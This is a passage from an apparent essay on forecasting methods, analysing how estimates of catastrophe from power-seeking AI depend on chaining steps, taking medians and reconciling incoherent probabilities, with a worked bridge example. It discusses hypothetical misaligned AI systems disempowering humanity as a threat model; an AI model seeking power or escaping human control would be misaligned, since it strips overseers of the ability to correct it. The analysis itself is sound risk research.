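The final medians for the steps multiply to 0.2%, but the median overall figure was 1%, five times as high. The group seems to have judged the whole event much more likely than its estimates of the steps imply. Carlsmith noted that the medians also imply only a 0.5% chance of full disempowerment. The superforecasters therefore seem to have thought a catastrophe from disempowerment twice as likely as disempowerment itself, which would be the conjunction fallacy if one person had given both numbers.

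No individual needs to have made a mistake, however. Suppose three forecasters judge an event with two steps:

| Forecaster | Step one | Step two, given step one | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Each forecaster multiplies correctly and reports the product as their overall figure. The median overall figure is 0.09, but multiplying the median estimates for the two steps gives 0.01, because those medians come from different people. The ninefold gap is therefore not evidence about how anyone reasons.

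The error can also go the other way. If the third forecaster gives 0.9 for both steps, the products are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, with a median of 0.09 again. The median for each step is now 0.9, so multiplying the medians gives 0.81. This happens when most forecasters strongly doubt one step but disagree about which, because the median for each step leaves out the doubts of whoever is most sceptical about it.

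The superforecasters' first-round answers fit this second pattern. One person gave timelines a 9% chance and disempowerment 50%, while another gave timelines 80% and disempowerment 0.1%. Multiplying the six medians gives 0.9%, but the median of the 20 individual products that can be calculated is only about 0.14%. Most of the superforecasters were therefore far more sceptical of the whole argument than the group's medians for the premises suggest.

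Between the two rounds, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall figure rose from 0.3% to 1%. The superforecasters' overall judgments would therefore have looked three times too low for their step-by-step estimates in the first round and five times too high in the second. The spreadsheet doesn't include the individual forecasts from the final round, so nobody outside the project can check how much of the second gap comes from taking medians. More people had also joined by then.

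A group that wants to know whether its members judge the whole differently from the steps should multiply each person's step estimates together and compare the product with that person's overall figure. It should take a median, of either the products or the differences, only after doing this for each person.

The medians still show where the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith. In May 2023 their figures gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with 21% on his. For the last three, their combined probability was 0.5% and his was 25%. They expected companies to build hard-to-align systems, but thought people would almost always stop those systems from doing lasting damage.

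Carlsmith changed his estimate only slightly in response. He had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers than his, and the written reviews had not changed his view much. He also thought that superforecasters were less proven on questions about the distant future, and that the last premise was mostly a matter of ethics, where their record gave him little reason to defer to them.

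### The separate questions about AGI

The superforecasters also answered questions that did not use the six premises. Their medians were a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They gave a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying this by the 40% produces the 2.4% that seemed to conflict with their 1% for the six premises.

The two totals describe different events. The 2.4% covers the period up to 2200, while the 1% stops at 2070. The 2.4% also covers any loss of control over AGI, whether or not the other premises are true. For example, it would include a catastrophe in which aligned systems were easy to build but someone carelessly deployed a misaligned one.

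In other ways, the 1% covers more. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070, twice the figure for AGI. A system that makes its own plans and is better than people at hacking and strategy could be an APS system without matching people at everything else. If such a system caused a catastrophe before anyone built AGI, that would count towards the 1% but not necessarily towards the 2.4%. Neither event includes the other, so coherence doesn't require either total to be higher.

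The 2.4% is also the product of two medians, so it may not match what any forecaster believed. A person who considered AGI very likely by 2070 might also have considered it especially dangerous, or especially easy to control. The figure leaves out catastrophes from AGI that arrives after 2070, so it isn't a complete estimate for the period up to 2200.

A fairer test would ask the same people two questions with the same deadline, definition of the AI systems and outcome. One question would list the premises, and the other would only describe the outcome. The survey's question about the multiple-stage fallacy came close to this, so its answers would be worth collecting from the individual reviews.

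### Other estimates

Superforecasters have also given low figures without being asked to multiply probabilities. In a 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters and about 30 specialists answered direct questions about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100, and the median specialist gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median superforecaster gave 2.1% and the median specialist 12%.

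*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed its forecasts much over four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments. One participant later objected that there had been hardly any argument in their subgroup.

These results suggest that the superforecasters' low figures for Carlsmith's argument don't come only from its six-step form, since they were also well below the specialists when asked directly about extinction. The comparison is loose, because extinction is a narrower outcome than permanent loss of power, and the specialists in the tournament were not the same people as Carlsmith's reviewers. But if multiplying were the main reason for the low figures, the superforecasters should have been much closer to the specialists on the direct question.

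More recent publications rarely include both step-by-step and overall estimates. The 2025 paper on the economics of p(doom) has a chain of steps but no expert figures for them, and the large surveys of AI researchers collect only the overall probability. The fullest sets of both estimates for AI catastrophe therefore still date from 2021 to 2023, and their numbers, especially those for timelines, are best read as a record of what people thought then.

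## Counting steps to catastrophe or steps to survival

Carlsmith's six premises are steps towards catastrophe, so doubting any of them makes catastrophe look less likely. If a forecaster listed steps towards survival instead, doubts would make catastrophe look more likely. Suppose catastrophe needs five things to happen, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance given the earlier ones. The chance of catastrophe is then about 3%. If the same forecaster lists five things that survival needs and gives each a 90% chance, again given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is about 59%, which leaves about 41% for catastrophe.

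The same hesitant person could give both sets of answers, because none of the ten figures seems extreme. Someone who answered 50% every time would put the chance of catastrophe at 3% with the first list and 97% with the second.

A survival chain has to name other things that must go right. Rewording the first list as ways to avoid catastrophe doesn't produce the second list, because the answer is still 3%.

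Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe and subtract the product from 100% to get the chance of survival assume that humanity survives whenever one of those steps fails. Those who do the same with the steps to survival assume that catastrophe follows whenever one of those steps fails. These assumptions conflict in any future where a step on each list fails, and much of the disagreement is about such futures.

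### Soares's survival chain

Soares argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format. Carlsmith's positively phrased version didn't reassure him, because it says that survival needs only one thing to go right. Being equally uncertain about each step then pushes the estimate of survival towards 63 in 64.

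Carlsmith's three-premise version doesn't fit this account well, because its total was no higher than the original's. Soares's own answers are better evidence for it. His three figures multiplied to 77%, but his quick figures for all six premises multiplied to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he had set his later conditional probabilities too low.

Soares thought the remedy was to describe survival, too, as a set of conditions that must all hold. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and works on it competently. Someone trying to be modest might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives survival a 22.5% chance. Soares said these weren't his own numbers.

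Carlsmith answered that the result depends mainly on whether humanity needs all three conditions, and that the probability of this is clearly below 100%. A less competent research community might still solve an easy problem, for example. If humanity would also survive in 30% of the cases where at least one condition is missing, its chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 46%.

Soares wrote a longer survival list under his forum name, So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI above 90% within our lifetimes. His list has 16 main requirements in three groups:

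- The state of the world must allow a good outcome. For example, some organisation needs enough time to build an aligned system and use it safely.
- Researchers must solve the technical problem, which includes noticing every lethal difficulty early enough to fix it.
- The organisation that gets there first must behave well. Its managers need to tell real solutions from fake ones, and its staff must not leak the technology.

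He gave no probabilities for the separate requirements. At 90% each, given the earlier ones, all 16 would have a 19% chance.

Soares's list depends on several premises. He assumes that people will face a real alignment problem under time pressure. He also assumes, without listing it, that humanity couldn't survive a badly misaligned AGI. And he expects people to handle AGI about as badly as he thinks the US government handled COVID-19.

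Soares anticipated the charge that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He accepted that some requirements can substitute for others and that a world able to meet one is more likely to meet the rest, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities. The chance of survival also can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about human competence, no matter how many problems he lists. His estimate therefore depends mainly on how likely he is to be wrong about that, and much less on the length of the list.

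*Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, a forum post loosely inspired by a conversation with Soares, reduces the requirements to technical research, careful deployment decisions, and coordination between developers. On this view, avoiding catastrophe takes enough combined success across the three, so unusually good coordination might make up for weaker research.

### Lifland's safe states

Lifland made a related objection in his review, which Carlsmith added to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* in October 2022. He thought the question should be whether humanity will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not whether it will avoid catastrophe. Players of strategy games often aim for a position from which they will probably win. For AI, the final position would be one in which aligned systems are in use and almost nobody could create a dangerous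 misaligned one. An intermediate position might be an agreement between the main developers to slow down while weaker AI systems help with safety research and watch for dangerous systems.

One of Lifland's premises is that safety has to hold for every developer. A list of steps to catastrophe encourages readers to picture one AI system and ask whether it would take over, when the outcome depends on whether any system does. If 20 developers each have an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 46%. Fischhoff's participants made a similar mistake when they underestimated the chance that at least one of 12 gambles would pay off. Lifland's other premise is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, even when a safe state is hard to reach and such probabilities are justified.

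Carlsmith agreed that the outcome depends on whether any developer deploys a system that disempowers humanity. But he thought that asking about a near-ideal future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing aligned AI, disappointing but survivable futures, and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that even a forecaster who cares only about obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

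Lifland's question is useful, but the chance of not reaching a safe state by 2070 isn't the chance of catastrophe by then. Countries with nuclear weapons have avoided nuclear war for decades without making it impossible. AI could likewise remain dangerous for a long time without causing a catastrophe by 2070. A forecaster who uses Lifland's framing therefore needs three outcomes: catastrophe, a safe state, and neither yet.

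### Which extreme is cautious?

If people hesitate to give extreme probabilities, it matters which end of the scale they think of as extreme. Readers argued about this in April and May 2021 in comments on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit Soares's posts, pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". He thought a person would naturally expect a catastrophe from the way the world looked, and asked what evidence would raise Carlsmith's figure if the existing evidence didn't.

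Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, denied that estimates of 5% and 95% are equally extreme. He argued that people building an AI that permanently disempowers them is a specific event, and most events that specific never happen, so a forecaster should start low and raise the estimate only as far as the argument for the event justifies. For the event to happen, people must be able to build such a system, decide to build it, and fail to stop it from turning on them. But Christiano accepted that some of these steps may be very likely, and he thought that if one cause would explain several of them, forecasters should estimate the probability of that cause.

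Christiano's starting point is sound for most specific events, but whether it suits catastrophe depends on how specific an event catastrophe is. If many different failures end in humans losing control, a forecaster who describes one of them in detail makes the whole category look less likely than it is. Bensinger's starting point can err in the opposite direction, since a future can look natural to someone only because they have spent years thinking about it.

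Bensinger also quoted an essay in which Yudkowsky criticised the physicist Enrico Fermi for estimating a 10% chance that splitting uranium would release neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Yudkowsky thought the physics of the time gave no reason for such a low figure. The example shows that a low estimate of a dramatic event can be badly wrong, but Yudkowsky chose it knowing how it turned out, as he did with Trump's nomination.

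Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, tried to answer Bensinger's question about evidence. If people were much worse at coordinating, he said, there might have been a nuclear war after 1945, and planes would crash far more often. Carlsmith mentioned other possible evidence, such as a record of successfully predicting similar catastrophes decades ahead. He agreed that being cautious about what to prepare for means paying attention to the higher estimates, but he saw risks in both understating and exaggerating the probability when making a best estimate of what will happen.

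### The same error in reverse

Gregory Lewis, who had used chains of up to four steps in his own forecasting, warned in the same discussion that either structure can mislead people. Someone who lists several routes to an outcome, none of them too improbable, may conclude too quickly that the outcome is very likely.

The arithmetic mirrors that of the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose there are 12 mutually exclusive routes to a catastrophe, each with a true chance of 1%, for a total of 12%. Someone who judges each route to be 4% likely gets 48%. Experiments on support theory showed that naming plausible routes tends to raise people's estimates even without adding. Few people add up such figures. More often, they say that the case for an outcome is disjunctive and leave readers to assume that the outcome is likely.

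MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) claims that any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would let an AI skilled in science and engineering quickly outperform people. If there were five such advantages, each with an independent 50% chance, the chance of at least one would be 97%. If all five depended on the same disputed assumption, the chance could be as low as 50%. The number of advantages is therefore weak evidence until someone shows that the doubts about them are independent.

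A list of requirements for survival can mislead in the same way that Carlsmith's critics say his premises do. Suppose a claim has a true probability of 90%, and someone divides it into 24 smaller claims that must all be true. If they assign each one 95% and treat them as independent, they get 29%. To recover 90%, they would have to assign an average of 99.6% to each claim, which sounds absurdly confident.

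Suppose a pessimist says that 24 things will change between AI systems that people can still correct and systems too powerful to correct, and that a safety method must survive every change. If the method has a 95% chance of surviving each one, multiplying again gives a 29% chance of success. That figure is far too low if a method that survives the first few changes is very likely to survive the others.

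To make pictures people like, an image generator has to get hands, birds, colours and composition right. Someone might once have multiplied the chances of getting each one right and concluded that success was very unlikely. Developers solved these problems largely together, with the same general methods. But they had many attempts, and a bad picture did little harm. Pessimists about AI think that the first serious failure of a very powerful system would leave no second attempt. So the comparison with image generators counters the claim that 24 problems need 24 separate successes, but not the claim that people have to succeed the first time.

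### What makes one structure better

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities of the steps. He thought the skill is in splitting an argument into as many steps as it really has. For AI catastrophe, he considered three steps close to the minimum: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

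Each list should contain only required steps, and having both lists makes this easier to check. If a step required for catastrophe fails, humanity survives, so every step required for survival must have happened. For example, Carlsmith's first premise is that people become able to build the relevant systems by 2070. If they don't, humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe until 2070 even if alignment is very hard and researchers are careless. Survival therefore requires an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture at most if the technology arrives, and the survival list should include that condition.

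Carlsmith thought his own list passed this test fairly well, because any story of catastrophe from power-seeking AI involves enormous damage and the loss of human power.

The structure should also make shared causes explicit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies respond competently to AI. If they do, each of five survival steps has a 95% chance, and if they don't, each has a 40% chance. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 67.5% chance, and multiplying five of these gives 14%. The correct figure is 39%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Carlsmith suggested making such a cause a separate premise, as Silver could have done by asking whether Trump was an effective campaigner.

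Success on some steps instead makes success on others less likely. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to powerful AI may reduce some dangers but increase the danger that a few people gain too much power. If survival requires avoiding both kinds of danger, a forecaster who ignores this tradeoff will overestimate the chance of survival.

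Finally, forecasters need some evidence for each conditional probability. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about how people would react if AI caused a disaster that fell short of catastrophe. Soares cited COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars but, he predicted, would not lead to a worldwide ban on the riskiest virus research. Carlsmith found this fairly persuasive but cited the strong public reactions to the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less damage than COVID-19. Neither comparison is close, but readers can examine both. Evidence is much harder to find on whether a company's managers will recognise a false solution to a problem that nobody has yet solved.

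### Comparing the two chains

A forecaster can write both chains and compare them, as Soares recommended. The chains need the same deadline and definitions, and each must end with the outcome itself, catastrophe or survival. The products of their step probabilities then can't add up to more than 100%. If they add up to less, the remainder is the probability that neither chain is completed.

| Catastrophe chain | Survival chain | Remainder | What the comparison reveals |
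|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 59% | 38% | The answer depends on how the remaining cases end |
| 3% | 3% | 94% | The lists are too narrow, or hesitation has lowered every step |
| 40% | 59% | 1% | The chains agree |
| 60% | 59% | −19% | At least one product is too high |

In the first row, the probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from 3% to 41%. To narrow this down, the forecaster has to describe some of the cases that make up the 38% in between, such as one in which a dangerous system escapes control but never gains decisive power. If half of that 38% ends in catastrophe, the total is 22%.

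Subtracting Carlsmith's 5% and the 22.5% in Soares's example from 100% leaves about 72%. Carlsmith would expect nearly all of these remaining cases to end in survival, while Soares would expect most to end in ruin. *The Problem* is close to Soares's position. It argues that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, though it also holds that governments could prevent this. Adding steps to either list won't settle the disagreement, which is about what happens when some things go wrong and others go right. Both sides need to give reasons and probabilities for those cases.

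## Reconciling two estimates that disagree

When a direct estimate conflicts with a step-by-step one, at least one figure has to change. Suppose a town planner gives a new bridge a 20% chance of opening by 2030. A week later, the planner estimates a 50% chance that the council will approve the bridge, a 40% chance that the government will pay for it if the council approves, and a 25% chance that it will open by 2030 if it is approved and funded. Multiplying these gives 5%.

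The planner should first check that both figures describe the same event. If a private company could pay for the bridge and charge tolls, the 20% might include that possibility while the 5% doesn't. The figures would then be compatible, and averaging them would be a mistake. Suppose, though, that the government is the only possible source of money, so the two figures conflict.

### Why an incoherent set needs repair

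*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) describes two arguments for coherence by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. One is about betting. If the planner treats both estimates as fair prices, they will sell for 5 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge opens, and buy an identical ticket for 20 cents. They lose 15 cents whether or not the bridge opens.

The other argument is about accuracy. De Finetti scored forecasts by squared error and showed that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. The table shows this for the planner's two figures. Each penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the figures and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bridge opens and 0 if it doesn't.

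| Figures for the bridge | Penalty if it opens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 1.543 | 0.043 |
| 12.5% both times | 1.531 | 0.031 |

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the same result for every continuous scoring rule that is "proper", meaning that people get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. Squared error is proper, but the plain distance between forecast and outcome isn't, because someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects an error of 0.48 if they say 60% and 0.47 if they say 65%. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines which other rules give the same result.

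The theorem guarantees that a better set exists, but not that this set is close to the truth. If only 3% of bridges like this one open on time, the planner would do better to use 5% both times and drop the 20%. The theorem doesn't support that change, because it scores worse than the original pair if the bridge does open. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer using 5% both times over using 20% both times. Both are coherent, and Predd and colleagues also proved that no other set beats a coherent one in every case.

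The better set also depends on the scoring rule. In Predd and colleagues' proof, it is the coherent set closest to the original estimates, and the rule sets the measure of distance. With squared error, the closest single figure to 5% and 20% is their ordinary average, 12.5%. With a logarithmic penalty, which grows very large when someone gives a tiny probability to something that happens, the closest figure is about 10%, their average in log-odds.

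### Treating each figure as a noisy reading

Surveyors have a similar problem when their measurements of angles and distances don't fit together. They assume that a consistent set of true values exists and that each measurement has some error, then use geometry to estimate the true values. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) applied this idea to beliefs in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, assuming that a person has coherent underlying probabilities but reports them with random errors.

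Someone using their method first decides how large the error in each stated figure is likely to be. Lindley and colleagues asked one person for a range around each probability and treated a wider range as a sign of larger errors. The next step is to find the coherent probabilities that make this sum as small as possible:

sum of weight × (stated figure − coherent figure)²

Each weight is one divided by the variance of that figure's error, so the less reliable figures move further.

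In one of their examples, someone gives themselves a 40% chance of developing cancer, a 70% chance of dying from it if they do, and a 35% chance overall of dying from cancer. Multiplying the two steps gives 28%. If the errors in all three figures are independent and equally large in percentage points, the product is more reliable than the direct estimate, because multiplying by a fraction shrinks an error. A one-point mistake in the 40%, for example, changes the product by only 0.7 points. The product therefore gets about one and a half times the weight of the direct estimate, and the reconciled figure is 31%.

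The same assumption has a much stronger effect on the planner's three steps. Each step's error shrinks when it is multiplied by the other two fractions, so the product gets about 15 times the weight of the direct estimate, and the reconciled figure is 6%. Lindley and colleagues thought that log-odds might suit small probabilities better. If all four of the planner's figures have equally large errors in log-odds, the product is slightly less reliable than the direct estimate, and the reconciled figure is about 11%.

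If the errors in the two estimates are correlated, the reconciled figure is less certain than it looks. In another example, about the chance of an energy crisis, combining a direct estimate of 70% with an indirect one of 65% gave 67%, whether the errors were independent or moderately correlated. The combined estimate was three times as precise as the direct one if the errors were independent, but only one and a half times as precise if they were moderately correlated (precision is one divided by the variance).

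Finding out what someone believes is also different from deciding what to expect yourself. Lindley and colleagues imagined a weather forecaster who always says 60% before a rainy day and 40% before a dry one. When the forecaster says 60%, they believe the chance of rain is 60%, but a listener who knows their record should be sure of rain. A listener can correct a forecast this way only if the forecaster has a record on similar questions, and nobody has one for AI catastrophe.

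### Finding the nearest coherent set

Osherson and Vardi proposed a method in 2006 that doesn't require anyone to estimate the errors. Collins and colleagues describe it as finding the coherent set closest to the stated one, where the distance is:

distance = √(sum of (stated figure − coherent figure)²)

Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, a 20% chance that it was Buzz Aldrin, and a 75% chance that it was one of the two. The third figure should equal the sum of the first two, which is 90%, so the set is off by 15 points. The nearest coherent set splits the correction equally among the three figures, giving 65%, 15% and 80%. The Euclidean distance between the two sets, about 0.09, measures how incoherent the original estimates were.

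This is the same sum that Lindley and colleagues minimise, with equal weights. For a chain, equal weights strongly favour the steps. The nearest coherent set to the planner's four figures has steps of 52%, 42% and 28%, which multiply to 6%. The direct estimate falls by 14 points, and no step moves by more than about three. For the steps to multiply to 20%, they would have to rise to about 79%, 63% and 40%, a much larger change overall than lowering the one direct figure. The method would give the same answer if the planner had based the direct estimate on long experience and guessed the steps.

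The result also depends on how the planner writes down the chain. The same beliefs can be written as a 50% chance of approval, a 20% chance of approval and money, and a 5% chance of all three steps. The coherent set of probabilities nearest to these figures and the direct estimate keeps the first two figures and puts the chance of all three steps at 12.5%. This raises the implied chance of the last step from 25% to 62.5%, which the planner may find absurd.

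Experiments nevertheless suggest that repair usually helps. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019), people judged both future events and events with known probabilities, sometimes by giving a probability directly and sometimes by comparing events with one another. Making the judgments coherent improved accuracy in every case. Collins and colleagues note that when the rules involve only adding and subtracting, as in the moon example, the nearest coherent set is unique and the improvement is mathematically guaranteed. That guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a chain of conditional probabilities, which involves multiplication.

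### Giving consistent people more weight

With several forecasters, it is possible to go further and give more weight to the more coherent ones. In 2013, Karvetski and colleagues calculated each person's distance from coherence and then the weight:

weight = ((largest distance in the group − own distance) ÷ largest distance)^β

A larger β gives the most coherent people a greater share of the weight. Suppose three people have distances of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and their repaired estimates for an event are 10%, 20% and 40%. With β = 1, their weights are 1, 0.67 and 0, and the weighted average is 14%, compared with 23% if everyone counts equally. This rule always gives the least coherent person no weight, so Collins and colleagues prefer one in which the weight falls exponentially with distance.

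Karvetski and colleagues tested 58 students on 60 topics such as the moon landing. One group judged related statements one after another, and the other judged them far apart. When Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data, weighting people by how coherent their answers were reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with weighting everyone equally, and it worked better when the statements were far apart. Someone who is guessing can easily be consistent when related statements appear together, but will probably have forgotten their answer 60 questions later. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will still answer consistently.

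The 21.4% may be somewhat inflated. Collins and colleagues measured the absolute difference between estimate and truth, which rewards exaggeration on true-or-false questions. Their strongest weightings also tended to select people who were both coherent and certain.

They also used data from 2,858 people who had worked out probabilities from statistics about imaginary turtles. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%, but these problems required people to apply the rules of probability, so coherence and accuracy were nearly the same skill. Four people who had answered 50% to everything still scored as coherent. Because of people like them, the strongest weighting sometimes did worse with 100 judges than with 25.

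Coherence on one question is a weaker guide to accuracy on a different question. Fan and colleagues found that weighting helped less on questions unrelated to those used to set the weights, and that the benefit varied with the method. Collins and colleagues found almost no reliable gain on the trivia questions when they based the weights on each person's coherence on other topics and related statements had appeared together. Wright and colleagues report a 1994 study that, like Wright's 1988 experiment, found no link between coherence and calibration. Collins and colleagues think both studies were too small to detect one. They also point out that the coherence measure let errors in opposite directions cancel, while the accuracy measure didn't.

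Weighting the published AI forecasts by coherence would mostly favor forecasters who multiplied their step estimates to get the total. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers seem to have done this, so Lifland's 30% and Thorstad's 0.00002% would both count as coherent, while Kokotajlo's forecast would get less weight. To learn anything from coherence, researchers would have to ask about the steps and the whole event far enough apart that people couldn't simply multiply.

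### Averaging the planner's two figures

Coherence weighting can't help the planner, who is only one person. The simplest option is to average the two totals in log-odds. A 5% chance has odds of 1 to 19, and the logarithm of 1/19 is −2.94. A 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4, and the logarithm of 1/4 is −1.39. The average is −2.17, or a 10.3% chance. If the direct estimate gets twice the weight, the average is −1.91, or about 13%.

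A very small figure barely affects an average taken in percentage points. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 20% is about 10%, almost the same as the average of zero and 20%, but the log-odds average is 1.6%. However, a careless tiny figure can dominate a log-odds average. If the planner's product had been as low as Thorstad's, the log-odds average would be about 0.02%, even with a direct estimate of 20%.

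| Method | Chance that the bridge opens by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Multiply the steps | 5% |
| Nearest coherent set to the three steps and the direct estimate | 6% |
| Average in log-odds, product counted twice | 8% |
| Average in log-odds, equal weights | 10% |
| Noisy readings, with equal errors in log-odds | 11% |
| Average in percentage points | 12.5% |
| Average in log-odds, direct estimate counted twice | 13% |
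| Direct estimate | 20% |

All of these come from the same four judgments. They differ because of assumptions about which judgments are more reliable, and the arithmetic can't show which assumptions are right.

The planner can test them by carrying the compromise back to the steps. Going from 5% to 10.3% roughly doubles the product, so each of the three steps has to rise by a factor of about 1.27. The revised steps are:

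- The council approves the bridge: 64% instead of 50%.
- The government then pays: 51% instead of 40%.
- The bridge then opens by 2030: 32% instead of 25%.

If a step had started at 90%, this factor would have pushed it above 100%. Multiplying each step's odds by about 1.5 avoids the problem and gives 60%, 50% and 34%.

The planner then asks which of these figures they can't accept. Perhaps 64% seems reasonable because a recent election brought in councillors who support the bridge, and 32% seems possible too. But the government has paid for only four of the last ten bridges of this kind, so the planner uses 40% for that step. With the other two revised figures, the three steps multiply to 8%. To keep the total at 10%, the other two would have to rise to about 72% and 36%, and the planner can ask whether those are believable.

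If the planner rejects all three revisions for good reasons, the direct estimate was probably too high. If all three seem fine, the planner should also try 79%, 63% and 40%, the step probabilities that would give the full 20%. The aim is to find which step the disagreement is about and look for evidence on it. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor does something similar when it researches the points where copies of a model disagree.

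This check can mislead, because people who have just seen a revised figure may stay close to it. A planner who writes down the reasons for each original estimate before calculating the revisions can compare the revisions with those reasons.

### Where the weights come from

Lindley and colleagues quote a complaint by the statistician Leonard Savage, who had helped develop the theory of personal probability. People can use the theory to find conflicts among their opinions, but it gives "no guidance for choosing" among the ways to resolve them. Savage observed that people give up the opinions they feel unsure of and keep those they feel sure of, but he knew of no way to make "sure" and "unsure" precise.

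Lindley and colleagues made these ideas precise by giving each figure a variance, but someone still has to supply the variances, which they considered the main practical obstacle to their method. They acknowledged that one could simply ask people to resolve their own inconsistencies, but thought a formal model would show people what information they needed.

A variance also describes only random error. Their method assumes that each estimate is right on average, but most of the evidence on whole-event and step-by-step estimates concerns errors that tend to go in one direction. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, the truth may lie between them, and the weights should depend on which is further off. If both are too high, any average of them is too high as well. Under the noise model, both are too high when most of the steps are unlikely, as the planner's are. With a misreading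 rate of 10%, the model would correct the product to 3.5% and the direct estimate to 12.5%, and their average in log-odds would be about 7% instead of 10%. A forecaster who knows the likely bias should therefore correct each estimate before averaging.

The weights also depend on how the planner arrived at each figure. Suppose the planner had multiplied the steps first, thought that 5% sounded low, and said 20% instead. The 20% would already take the chain into account, so averaging it with the 5% would count the chain twice. If the planner raised the figure because of a real consideration, such as a law that will soon speed up construction, the planner should keep the 20% or account for the law in the relevant step. If 5% only felt too low, the 20% adds almost no information. In Lindley and colleagues' formula for correlated errors, a figure that repeats another with extra random error gets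 no weight.

If the planner instead chose the step probabilities to fit the 20%, as people coloured Fischhoff's spinners to fit a target, the planner should discard the 5% and judge each step afresh.
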